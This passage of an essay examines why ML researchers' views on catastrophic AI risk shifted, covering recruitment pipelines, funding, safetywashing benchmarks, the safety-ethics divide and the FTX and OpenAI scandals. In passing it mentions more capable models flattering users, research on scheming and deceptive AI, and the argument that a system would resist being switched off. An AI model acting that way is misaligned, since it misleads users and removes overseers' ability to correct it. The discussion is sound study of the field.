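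Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, signed the pause letter in 2023 and has called for strict regulation. But he worries mainly about misinformation, crime and unreliable systems, and has said that extinction does not greatly concern him for now. His signature shows how a list of names can make a movement look more united than it is.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against the argument in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and only as fast as institutions can absorb it. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which people can limit through auditing, monitoring and restricted access. In an earlier essay they argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide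 policy, because there are no similar past events from which to calculate them.

These sceptics speak freely and remain respected, so the new standing of AI safety has not made dissent disreputable across the field. Its effect may be weaker than a change of fashion but still important, because an ML researcher can now hold either view and point to a Turing laureate who agrees. This would protect people who already worried from stigma, but give others little reason to change their minds.

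### Telling a cascade from a change of mind

The same headlines can appear whether researchers became readier to speak or independently changed their minds, but anonymous surveys should differ. If researchers only became readier to speak, public statements should multiply while anonymous answers stay flat. If they changed their minds, anonymous answers should shift before public statements or at the same time. The surveys of 2022 and 2023 fit the first pattern. For 2026 there is only the small Cybernews poll, which is hard to compare with ESPAI.

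Timing alone cannot show whether there was a cascade, because news that reaches everyone at once also produces a burst of statements. A better test would compare people who saw the same news but had different colleagues. If there was a cascade, engineers whose team leaders signed the July letter early should have signed sooner than similar engineers whose leaders did not. The public list does not allow this comparison because it gives no dates and puts prominent people near the top.

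People's stated reasons help somewhat to show whether they changed their minds independently. Those who did should cite their own evidence and differ over the details, as Hinton and Bengio did. But someone who spoke up because it had become safe may sincerely give the same reasons, having held them privately for years.

An experiment could separate the two. A survey team could tell a random half of a company's researchers how many of their colleagues had signed a letter, then ask all the researchers for an anonymous estimate of the risk and whether they would sign under their names. If the information made people more willing to sign but left their estimates unchanged, it would have made speaking out feel safer, as a cascade requires. If it also raised their estimates, they would have treated their colleagues' signatures as evidence about the risk.

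## Recruitment, funding and the meaning of "safety"

Average opinion among ML researchers can also change because different people become ML researchers. The AI safety community has worked towards this for years and calls it field-building. The EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines the term as interventions to grow, shape or otherwise improve AI safety "as an intellectual community". By this definition, a programme can succeed without changing any established researcher's mind.

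### From reading group to job

The route often begins at university, where a computer science student who is uneasy about AI joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* or Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival. Members continue the discussion on online forums between meetings. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which grew out of effective altruism, advises the student and lists vacancies. The student then takes a structured reading course, such as those run by BlueDot Impact, and perhaps goes on to a boot camp or fellowship. The best-known fellowship, MATS, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a project lasting several months. A small grant may support the student until a job comes up at a non-profit, a government institute or an AI company. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the community, said in the Overthink podcast episode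 *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that someone working on alignment at Anthropic might earn $400,000.

People drop out along the way, and those who find the arguments weak have the least reason to stay. A worried author at NeurIPS may therefore have been persuaded of the risk argument at 19, in a reading group, before she became an ML researcher. In that case, the field gained a concerned member without any of its existing members changing their minds.

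Some recruits may not have weighed the argument even then. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that members of reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusion without understanding the reasons for it. Others notice that they are confused and believe it anyway. A recruit who cannot anticipate ML researchers' usual objections will convince few of them. The post also considers the opposite view, that people can do useful safety work without their own account of why it matters.

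### Four activities

Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton did the most detailed outside study of this recruitment. In 2022 they began looking at who was doing AI safety work, starting with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to effective altruist causes until his exchange went bankrupt that year. The resulting ethnography appeared in 2024 in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) quotes the issue's editors, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish. The study therefore appeared among work critical of the industry, though Ahmed describes most of her interviewees as very earnest.

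The team describes four activities that sustain the community, listed in a notice for a talk by Ahmed from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP). One is online community-building, through forums and career advice. 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and AI safety used to score well on neglect because so few people worked on it. Ahmed thinks it no longer does, given the money that has arrived since.

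Forecasting, the second activity, produces estimates of when advanced AI will come and how dangerous it will be, which give newcomers a reason to hurry. The third is research, much of which members post on forums without peer review and others quickly build on. The fourth is prize competitions, which pay people to attempt problems the community has chosen. The activities support one another. A forecast makes a problem look urgent, an adviser directs people to it, a forum gives them readers, and a prize can pay them before any employer would.

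Ahmed also found that many people wanted a community where they could discuss these ideas without stigma and be taken seriously. For them, AI safety's low standing elsewhere was a reason to join. If so, a rise in its standing should change who joins. Students need such a community less once they can raise the subject in any laboratory, while good pay and prestige attract people who care less about the argument.

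A study that starts from one fund will tend to find people who share funding and ideas, so it may overstate how unified AI safety is. Because the study covers people inside the community, it also cannot show how many ML researchers outside the community changed their minds. By 2025, Ahmed was presenting early results from further interviews (UC Santa Cruz, 2025).

### Persuasion and selection

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 are concerned about catastrophic risk. A recruitment drive then brings in 200 newcomers who are already concerned. Now 300 of the 1,200 researchers are concerned, so the share has risen from 10 to 25 per cent even though nobody changed their mind. Reaching the same share by persuasion alone would have meant convincing 150 of the original 900 sceptics.

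An anonymous survey would give the same result in both cases, and only surveying the same people again could distinguish them. The 150 converts would include senior people who sit on hiring committees and run laboratories, whereas the 200 recruits would mostly be junior. In the first case, all 900 sceptics are still there and may resent the newcomers.

The safety community is too small for its full-time recruits to account for most of the rise in support for more safety research, from 49 per cent in 2016 to 72 per cent in the 2024 round of ESPAI. That round went to about 16,000 authors, and the 2025 headcount found roughly 600 technical safety workers. Even if all 600 had been on the mailing list, they would have made up less than 4 per cent of it. If they were also three times as likely as others to reply, they would have been about a tenth of the respondents. Even if every one of them wanted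 more safety research, about 69 per cent of the other respondents would have had to want it too to produce the overall figure of 72 per cent.

They could account for a smaller change. On the same assumptions, if every safety worker put the chance of extinction or lasting disempowerment at 10 per cent or more, the share of other respondents who did so would be about 45 per cent rather than 51, which is no longer a majority.

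Selection can also work through people who never take a safety job. A student may leave a campus group worried about AI, write a thesis on computer vision, and answer the survey as an ordinary ML researcher. Nobody has counted such people, but the weak link between seniority and concern in ESPAI is some reason to doubt there are many.

### What the programmes count

Field-building organisations mostly measure how many people they attract. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020), a report on one round of grants, applications had tripled since the previous round. The fund's managers guessed that this was largely due to better outreach, particularly through 80,000 Hours' job board and newsletter. Applications they scored highly had only doubled, so their share of the total had fallen by a third. That fall would be expected if publicity had reached beyond the most committed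 people, but the managers were only guessing at the cause.

EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, an online compilation of estimates, reports that 37 per cent of a 2022 BlueDot cohort went on to work full-time in AI safety. It puts the cost of each career change at between $5,000 and $40,000, depending on how intensive the programme is, and describes ARENA, a training course for engineers, as less intensive than MATS. It also estimates that philanthropists spent $110–130 million on AI safety in 2024.

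None of these figures has a comparison group. People who apply for a course on AI safety are already interested, and some would have found a job in the field without it. If 25 per cent of the BlueDot cohort would have done so, the course caused only 12 career changes per 100 participants, and each one cost about three times as much as the simple calculation implies. Programmes often ask participants how much difference the training made, but people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, and grateful participants may overstate the effect. It would be better to compare participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place. A programme with more good applicants than places could improve the comparison further by choosing among the borderline cases at random.

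Paper and placement counts are also weak evidence of persuasion, and relying on them rewards programmes for producing more researchers. Forum contributor guneyulasturker reports a common view that the pipeline has become "over-optimized for researchers", and EA Crux Project names this as the field's main bottleneck. Someone who could explain the argument well to a sceptical department, or run an organisation, may add nothing to these counts.

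Arkose, which Vael Gates founded after interviewing ML researchers in 2022, offered one-to-one calls to professors, doctoral students and engineers who already had experience in machine learning, and found many of them by email. In early 2024 it had three staff and money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A programme like this is a better test of persuasion than a student fellowship, because anyone who changed their mind would already be in the field. But the number of calls would not measure persuasion, since people who accept a call have already shown interest. Arkose could have written to a random half of a list of researchers and surveyed everyone on the list a year later. The difference between the halves would show the invitation's effect, including on people who ignored it.

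### How a label widens

Money and prestige can also change what counts as safety. For example, a group might have spent years making image classifiers cope with unusual inputs and always called this work reliability. If a funder then announces grants for AI safety, the group might change its paper's title and rewrite two paragraphs of the introduction. The number of safety papers would go up by one, although the work would be the same. The group need not be dishonest, because its methods may well reduce some harm.

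Computer scientists have chosen a name with funding in mind before. According to a history of data cited by Ahmed, John McCarthy said he coined "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. The name helped set the work apart from related fields.

Funding for AI safety now reaches ordinary researchers through familiar channels. Ahmed mentions a pool of about $20 million that philanthropists helped to create through the US National Science Foundation. In 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropists in setting up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The fund chose a recent group of projects from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Researchers clearly want the money, but we can't tell from the number of proposals how many would have proposed something different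 if the grants had been for reliability.

People who begin with the risk argument can also drift away from it. A doctoral student who worries that a superhuman system might deceive its makers has no such system to study and lacks an agreed measure of success, which ML reviewers like to see. If she works instead on stopping users from tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, she has both a system and a measure, and she can finish before the next conference deadline. If enough students make this sensible choice, the easier problem will come to define the field.

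### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) named their paper *Safetywashing* after one form of relabelling, presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They asked whether models do better on well-known safety tests simply because they are more capable in general. If so, a company could train a larger model and announce its higher safety scores as progress without having done any safety research.

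They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination captured 71 per cent of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, reversing the test's scale where necessary so that higher meant safer, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models did worse on safety.

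| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on oversight | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in research on oversight | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
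| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Not seeking power or doing harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

The safety tests at the top of the table correlated with general capability at least as strongly as the capability tests correlated with one another (0.675 on average).

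Two of the highest correlations with capability belong to tests used for scalable oversight, a topic that Ren and colleagues describe as popular with effective altruists at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and largely ignored by other AI researchers. Outsiders seeking grants were therefore not the main source of the problem. The three bias tests in the table, on a subject that the safety community has often treated as marginal, were much less closely tied to capability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which has its own views about what the field should study, but the paper's criticism also applied to ETHICS, which Basart and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had helped to create.

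A high correlation does not make a line of research worthless. GPQA's creators wanted questions hard enough for experiments on whether people can get reliable answers from systems that know more than they do. Such an experiment's success depends on how much the supervision helps, which a model's raw score doesn't measure. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this argument but reply that existing evaluations fail to separate the effect of supervision from the model's own ability. Companies have since made GPQA a standard measure of scientific ability when they launch new models, which supports Ren and colleagues' reading of the score. The correlation test also doesn't measure a benchmark's quality, since a badly designed benchmark could have a low correlation too.

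The negative results may matter more for the risk argument. At least among the systems available in 2024, more capable models flattered users more, so general progress did not remove this fault and it needs its own research.

More recently, Navaie (2026) argued in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that ML usually rewards good average performance, whereas safety research has to rule out rare disasters. A system that behaves well 99.9 per cent of the time would impress most reviewers, but a safety researcher needs to know about the other 0.1 per cent. Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. The study cannot establish how common this problem is, because Navaie coded the papers alone while also proposing a new code of practice,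 and with so small a sample the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, the pilot suggests that alignment research may have adopted ML's conventions without adding the stricter checks its purpose requires.

### The case for a broad definition

The label "safety" can be widened without corrupting it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing and deploying AI systems. They say that many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice reserve the word for catastrophes that future systems might cause, or treat safety as a branch of engineering. These narrower uses leave research on bias, privacy and misinformation outside the field or at its edge.

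The two philosophers want people to judge each effort to reduce harm on its merits, without first sorting it by type. They also point out that a discipline's boundaries determine who reads whom, who works together and whom governments consult as experts. A narrow boundary could therefore keep useful people out. For example, a system can discriminate in a way that its outputs alone do not reveal, and it might deceive its overseers in the same way. Researchers worried about either problem need interpretability methods to see how the system reaches its answers. A specialist in discrimination who is told that her work is not safety may never share her methods with the people who study deception.

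Concern about AI catastrophe is older than the funding for it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. If money for that problem becomes money for AI harms in general, most of it could go to harms that are easier to demonstrate, which would be a loss for those who care mainly about catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could answer that this is right if those projects reduce more harm, but it is hard to compare the harms when one of them has never happened.

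Their definition also depends on a project's aim, which grant applicants can simply assert. Ren and colleagues propose a stricter rule that counts research goals as safety only if measurements can separate them from general progress in capability. Work on bias passes both tests. A project that sincerely aims at safety but improves only a capability score would pass only the first.

A broad definition of "safety" also makes the number of safety papers a poorer guide to how many researchers accept the risk argument.

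### Whom the funders pass over

A reader of Transformer commented that researchers who cannot pay for their own work have to suit a company, a university or a funder. For years the biggest philanthropic funder of AI safety by far was Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, complained that concern for its reputation had come to dominate Open Philanthropy's choices. He could think of hardly anyone who had helped to create the field and could still get its money for the work they thought most important. He listed Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, among those who could not. By his account, nobody announced a rule, but people who said strange or controversial things in public had their grants reduced or stopped.

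Habryka had an interest in the matter, because his own organisation was among those he said could no longer get funding. Others in the discussion disputed parts of his account. One replied that many early figures no longer needed grants because they worked for AI companies or governments. Another thought that Open Philanthropy funded little technical safety research of any kind and had only two people assigned to it. Habryka conceded that a few people on or near his list, such as Paul Christiano, could probably still get money. Open Philanthropy had also given Bostrom's institute £13.3 million in 2018, though Habryka's complaint was about its later policy.

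Open Philanthropy said publicly that it was withdrawing from some cause areas. Habryka called this misleading. He said that a group active in one of those areas could lose support for everything else it did, and that several of the funder's staff had confirmed this to him. According to another participant, Moskovitz has argued for bringing in other wealthy donors, which would give groups he prefers not to support other possible sources of funding.

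There is a reasonable case for such caution. If ML researchers judge an argument partly by who makes it, a funder that wants them to listen should prefer speakers they respect. One critic with experience of policy work accepted that safety advocates should avoid needless offence, and that the funder's gatekeeping might sometimes have prevented harm. But the critic also accused Open Philanthropy of holding back, as too inexperienced, people who wanted to tell policymakers plainly about the danger of losing control of AI. These are the recollections of a few people close to the funder, and some concern policy rather than ML. If they are accurate, AI safety became more respectable partly through the choice of who represented it, and some of the people passed over were the most willing to state the risk argument in full.

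## How association with the safety community can put researchers off

Open Philanthropy's caution, as Habryka described it, makes sense only if the wrong advocate can harm an argument. The finance-paper experiment suggests this can happen, since reviewers rejected the paper more often under an unknown author's name than with no name. A group can have a similar effect, because a researcher who hears an argument mostly from one group may come to see it as that group's opinion and hold any dislike of the group against the argument.

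Prominence makes this more likely. In the early 2010s, someone who came across the risk argument might not have known that a community was promoting it, but by 2023 the news often covered that community's donors, forums and open letters. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren’t binary — they’re plural*, observe that tensions between AI safety and the field of AI ethics were already years old, and that press coverage and open letters made them more conspicuous. They warn against what political scientists call sorting, in which people's opinions come to match those of their camp. In a sorted field, few people can act as "surprising validators", members of one camp who vouch for an idea from the other.

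No experiment seems to have tested whether ML researchers think less of the risk argument when it is attributed to the safety community. The evidence consists of interviews, publication counts and surveys mostly about other topics.

### A closed community

According to Transformer, the safety community has built its own substitute for academic life. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where new members must win the trust of existing ones even if they work on alignment professionally. In London and the San Francisco Bay Area, colleagues often live together or date one another. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared academics' wariness to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), so the outlet has little reason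 to exaggerate.

This insularity lowers the quality of the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability research ignore the established conferences and "reinvent" existing methods. Another team compared research on scheming AI to experiments about fifty years ago, in which scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into the animals' behaviour. The team took scheming seriously as a risk, but pointed out that most of the papers reporting it came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon.

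The community's vocabulary is another barrier. Its unfamiliar terms may slow outsiders down, although ML researchers are used to not knowing each other's terms. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a third of respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and 77 per cent had at most heard of "coherent extrapolated volition", Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. But 43 per cent had also at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning.

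The community's main defence is that academic publishing is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. ML researchers have moved to preprints for the same reason, and overworked reviewers increasingly hand papers to ChatGPT. These are good reasons not to wait for a journal, but a preprint is just as fast as a forum post and more likely to reach other ML researchers. David Krueger wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities usually gave him three reasons for avoiding ML venues, only the last of which concerned time. They already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write ML papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it.

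Outsiders also cannot check much of the work that depends on access to companies' models. Krueger said many researchers feel they must join a company to study the most advanced systems, although some company employees report having little more access than academics.

The distrust is mutual. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. One technical researcher suspected that people in AI safety were prejudiced against academia because they thought much of the good research had come from outside it.

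### The division between safety and ethics

AI ethics is the study of harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers. Many of its researchers regard the risk of extinction as speculative and object that focusing on it takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. According to Bristow and colleagues, they also see the safety community as a homogeneous group of privileged people, and some trace its ideas to eugenics. Safety researchers compare working only on present harms to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic, and complain that their critics use ridicule in place of argument.

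Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separately AI safety and AI ethics researchers work. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as ethics, and the remaining 9.5 per cent as mixed. They classified researchers by their papers and linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with a single paper.

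In this network, 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined two people from the same field. Given the sizes of the two groups, chance would produce about half. Roytburg and Miller could also connect 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher through a chain of at most five co-author links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the field labels at random.

The separation is probably real, but 83.1 per cent overstates it. Roytburg and Miller label authors using the same papers that show who worked with whom, so two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety researchers. More importantly, 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers had a mixed record. The published percentages (73.5 for safety, 68.2 for ethics and 83.1 overall) fit together exactly if the network has only two kinds of author, so Roytburg and Miller seem to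 have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each to one side.

They also argue that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two. But the figure was still 52.9 per cent with the safety and ethics labels randomly shuffled, so most of that dependence comes from the shape of the co-author network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else, rather than from the division between safety and ethics.

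Researchers in two fields can work apart without being hostile, since specialists mostly write with their own colleagues. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate how 3,555 papers in AI ethics and AI safety dealt with the other field, and checked a sample of the ratings themselves. By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers did not engage substantially with the other field's positions. Only 32 rejected the other field's framing outright, 26 of them from ethics (1.48 per cent of its papers) and six from safety (0.34 per cent). These small numbers are uncertain because the researchers' ratings at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and they revised some of their own after reading its reasons. Still, open attacks are evidently rare in research papers, however common they are in the press and on social media.

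Bristow and colleagues go further and call the division a false binary. Members of both fields want robust regulation, and both think technology companies usually neglect their responsibilities. The labels "near term" and "long term" are also misleading, because bias will not disappear soon and a loss of control might not be far off. For someone arrested because of a biased system, bias is a matter of safety. In Bo and colleagues' survey, 77 of the 93 respondents identified with more than one research area, which offers some support. But most of them came to the survey through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so they were probably unusually open to both.

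Some of the disagreement would remain without the labels. Bristow and colleagues think it stems partly from different views of how likely AI systems are to escape human control. Safety researchers also tend to care more about protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to care more about those who are worst off now. Money adds to the resentment. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees felt that even the conference meant to unite the fields favoured safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence".

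Most ML researchers belong to neither field, and how much this quarrel affects them is less clear. Someone who first hears the risk argument from a colleague in AI ethics may hear it described as a rival field's excuse for ignoring discrimination. None of these studies measures how often that happens.

### The suspicion that fear is good for business

When the chief executives of AI companies signed a statement about extinction, critics thought self-interest was a simpler explanation than sincere concern. In their view, saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful, which impresses investors, and strict rules could burden small competitors more than large companies. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), detractors of the 2023 letters accused prominent signatories of trying to shut out competitors for financial gain. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson called the one-sentence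 statement "openly regulatory interference".

Some ML researchers worry about exaggeration. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the UCL survey's open question about researchers' main worry. Hype came up in 5.1 per cent of answers, more often than alignment and control (4.0 per cent) or existential risk. But hype includes inflated claims about what AI can do for people, so these answers do not show that researchers see talk of extinction as a sales technique.

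The usual reply is that the concern is older than the companies. Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, and in 2003 Nick Bostrom described a machine that, told to make paperclips, turns everything it can reach into paperclips. DeepMind dates from 2010 and OpenAI from 2015. The companies therefore did not invent the argument to sell their products, though they could have found a use for it later. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, adds that the community includes people from many countries and professions, with different financial interests in AI. A commercial motive cannot explain why a philosopher with no shares in an AI company takes the same view as an executive.

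The suspicion fits the executives better, since those who signed the warning about extinction had mostly avoided the call for a pause. Yet companies also have reasons to play down the danger. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Another former employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. A policy manager at a non-profit, interviewed by Bo and colleagues, distrusted companies' research because companies want their models to look extremely robust. If these accounts are right, commercial pressure distorts what companies publish in both directions, and it isn't obvious that they exaggerate the risk overall.

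### FTX and the OpenAI board

Two scandals then damaged effective altruism. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor to the movement, was later convicted of fraud. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators saw the dismissal as a coup by people worried about safety. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days.

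That threat may be the closest thing to direct evidence of how ML practitioners reacted to either event. It is poor evidence of what the employees thought about AI risk, because they also had jobs, colleagues and valuable shares to protect, and their complaint was about the board's conduct.

No survey appears to have measured ML researchers' opinions of AI safety or effective altruism before and after either scandal. Most of the available figures concern effective altruists themselves. Rethink Priorities' *FTX community response survey results* shows that members' satisfaction with their community fell after the collapse. People who answered at different times may have differed in other ways, but satisfaction fell among both the more and the less engaged. The forum discussion *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA* reports that, of 951 members who rated their satisfaction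 before and after the collapse, 43 per cent gave a lower rating afterwards, 53 per cent the same rating and 4 per cent a higher one.

The public hardly connected effective altruism with FTX. In one survey, only 18 of the 233 respondents who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX when they explained what it meant or where they had come across it. A participant in the same discussion asked whether anyone had surveyed ML researchers and other groups close to the movement, and suspected that their opinions of it had fallen much more because they knew enough to make the connection. The person who replied said such data would be useful but knew of no plans to collect them.

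ESPAI surveyed ML authors before and after both events, which provides a weak, indirect test of their effect. Grace and colleagues found almost no change in support for more safety research between 2022, before FTX collapsed, and October 2023. Support was slightly higher in the 2024 round, after the board crisis. If the scandals had seriously discredited safety research, support should have fallen. But each round surveyed different people, the rapid progress of AI may have offset any damage, and someone can want more safety research while wanting nothing to do with effective altruists.

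Some observers did expect lasting damage. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who has studied effective altruists' campaigns on AI, as saying that the movement's reputation was deteriorating and that "backlash is coming". Her remark is at least evidence that critics were publicly using the association with effective altruism to argue against AI safety.

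### When a group's character is evidence

The Scientific American article also reports that some researchers distrust how ESPAI frames its questions about extinction because AI Impacts has taken money from effective altruist funders. O'Donovan and colleagues also mention AI Impacts' focus on existential risk when they criticise its survey. A funder's interests are a good reason to examine the questions closely, as Thomas Dietterich did. Once someone has examined them, though, only the wording matters, because a leading question from a neutral body would bias the answers just as much.

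The same reasoning applies to the risk argument. A researcher needs to consider a group's character only where she has to take the group's word for something. She can check for herself whether a system with almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, so the social ties between the people who first said so don't matter. But she has to rely on other people's judgement and honesty when they claim a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, or report an experiment on a model that only its owner can run, so groupthink and commercial interest are relevant there. If a hundred people share the same funders, friends and forum, she should also give their agreement much less weight than a hundred independent opinions.

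Even good reasons to distrust a source usually justify only ignoring its claims, not believing the opposite. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, its warning shouldn't change a researcher's estimate of the risk. She should lower her estimate only if she has reason to think the company is more likely to give the warning when the argument for the danger is unsound.

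Bankman-Fried's fraud is evidence about his honesty, and perhaps about the judgement of the leaders who trusted him, which should matter to donors and to anyone considering a job in the movement. But it has no bearing on whether training by reward can give a system goals that its makers did not intend, so rejecting that argument because of FTX is guilt by association. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers inside and outside the safety community reply similarly to the charge about eugenics. They say that the critics conflate separate ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe.

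Researchers have a better case when they use a group's reputation only to decide what to read. Nobody can examine every argument, and someone who has found several bad ones on a forum may reasonably spend her time elsewhere. She doesn't need to have an opinion on the risk argument, but she can't call it refuted without examining it.

The safety community could ask outsiders to take less on trust. Navaie proposes that alignment researchers routinely share their research materials and disclose attempts to refute their own claims, so that outsiders can challenge the results. This would help most with experiments, where outsiders have the best reasons for suspicion, and much less with forecasts of catastrophe, which depend on judgement even when every assumption is public.

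## Movement between safety work and capabilities research

Some people keep building powerful AI after accepting the risk argument, and others start because of it. The argument holds that AI may soon become immensely powerful and that its makers may fail to control it. A student who believes only the first claim may well want to help create what looks like the most important technology of her lifetime. One who believes both may decide that careful people should build it before careless people do.

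Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and came to lead the team that examined the beliefs behind its spending on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". A company could use the first three to attract investors. Only "AI bad" gives anyone a reason to hold back, and ML researchers seem to find it the hardest to accept, since ESPAI's respondents thought power-seeking was the least likely trait in future systems. Richard Ngo's hopeful hypothesis, that technical respect leads researchers to the argument and then to safety work, could therefore fail at the last step.

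### Why a warning can attract builders

Excitement is the simplest reason that people worried about AI safety move into capabilities research. Jacob Coxon, a British mathematician who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, and it helped to form his fear of rogue AI. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he later came to see AI as the most exciting opportunity on the planet and joined OpenAI in 2023. A friend tried to talk him out of working on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, because it could be dangerous for the world. Coxon carried on, and says he assumed that governments would slow development down if they ever had to. Besides the book, he was influenced by watching the program AlphaGo beat a top Go player and by the language model GPT-3, which he calls "the 'wow'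 moment".

Others build AI because they fear who else might build it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. It argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Any company that considers itself more careful than its competitors can make the same argument. The blogger Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, describes a chain in which OpenAI was meant to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and Elon Musk's xAI to stop Anthropic. The last link is doubtful, since Musk's quarrel when he founded xAI in 2023 was mainly with OpenAI, but the founders' own statements partly support the other links.

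Skills also transfer easily between safety and capabilities research. A course that teaches people to fine-tune a language model, study its internals and run experiments on it prepares them equally well for safety research and for making models more capable. Companies want people with these skills, whether or not those people have heard the argument about AI risk. Three of the six members of Coxon's team at the International Mathematical Olympiad ended up at AI companies.

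The pay at those companies also attracts researchers. Shazeda Ahmed's figure of $400,000 was for alignment work, so a researcher can earn well without doing capabilities research, though usually only at a company that does it. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would give up his equity for a 1 per cent better chance of surviving. He may well mean it, but this can't be tested because nobody can offer him that trade.

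### Companies founded by worried people

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen. Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, also funded Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute. The founders approached him around the time of the institute's 2010 Singularity Summit. The safety community therefore helped a capabilities company raise money when few investors would consider one.

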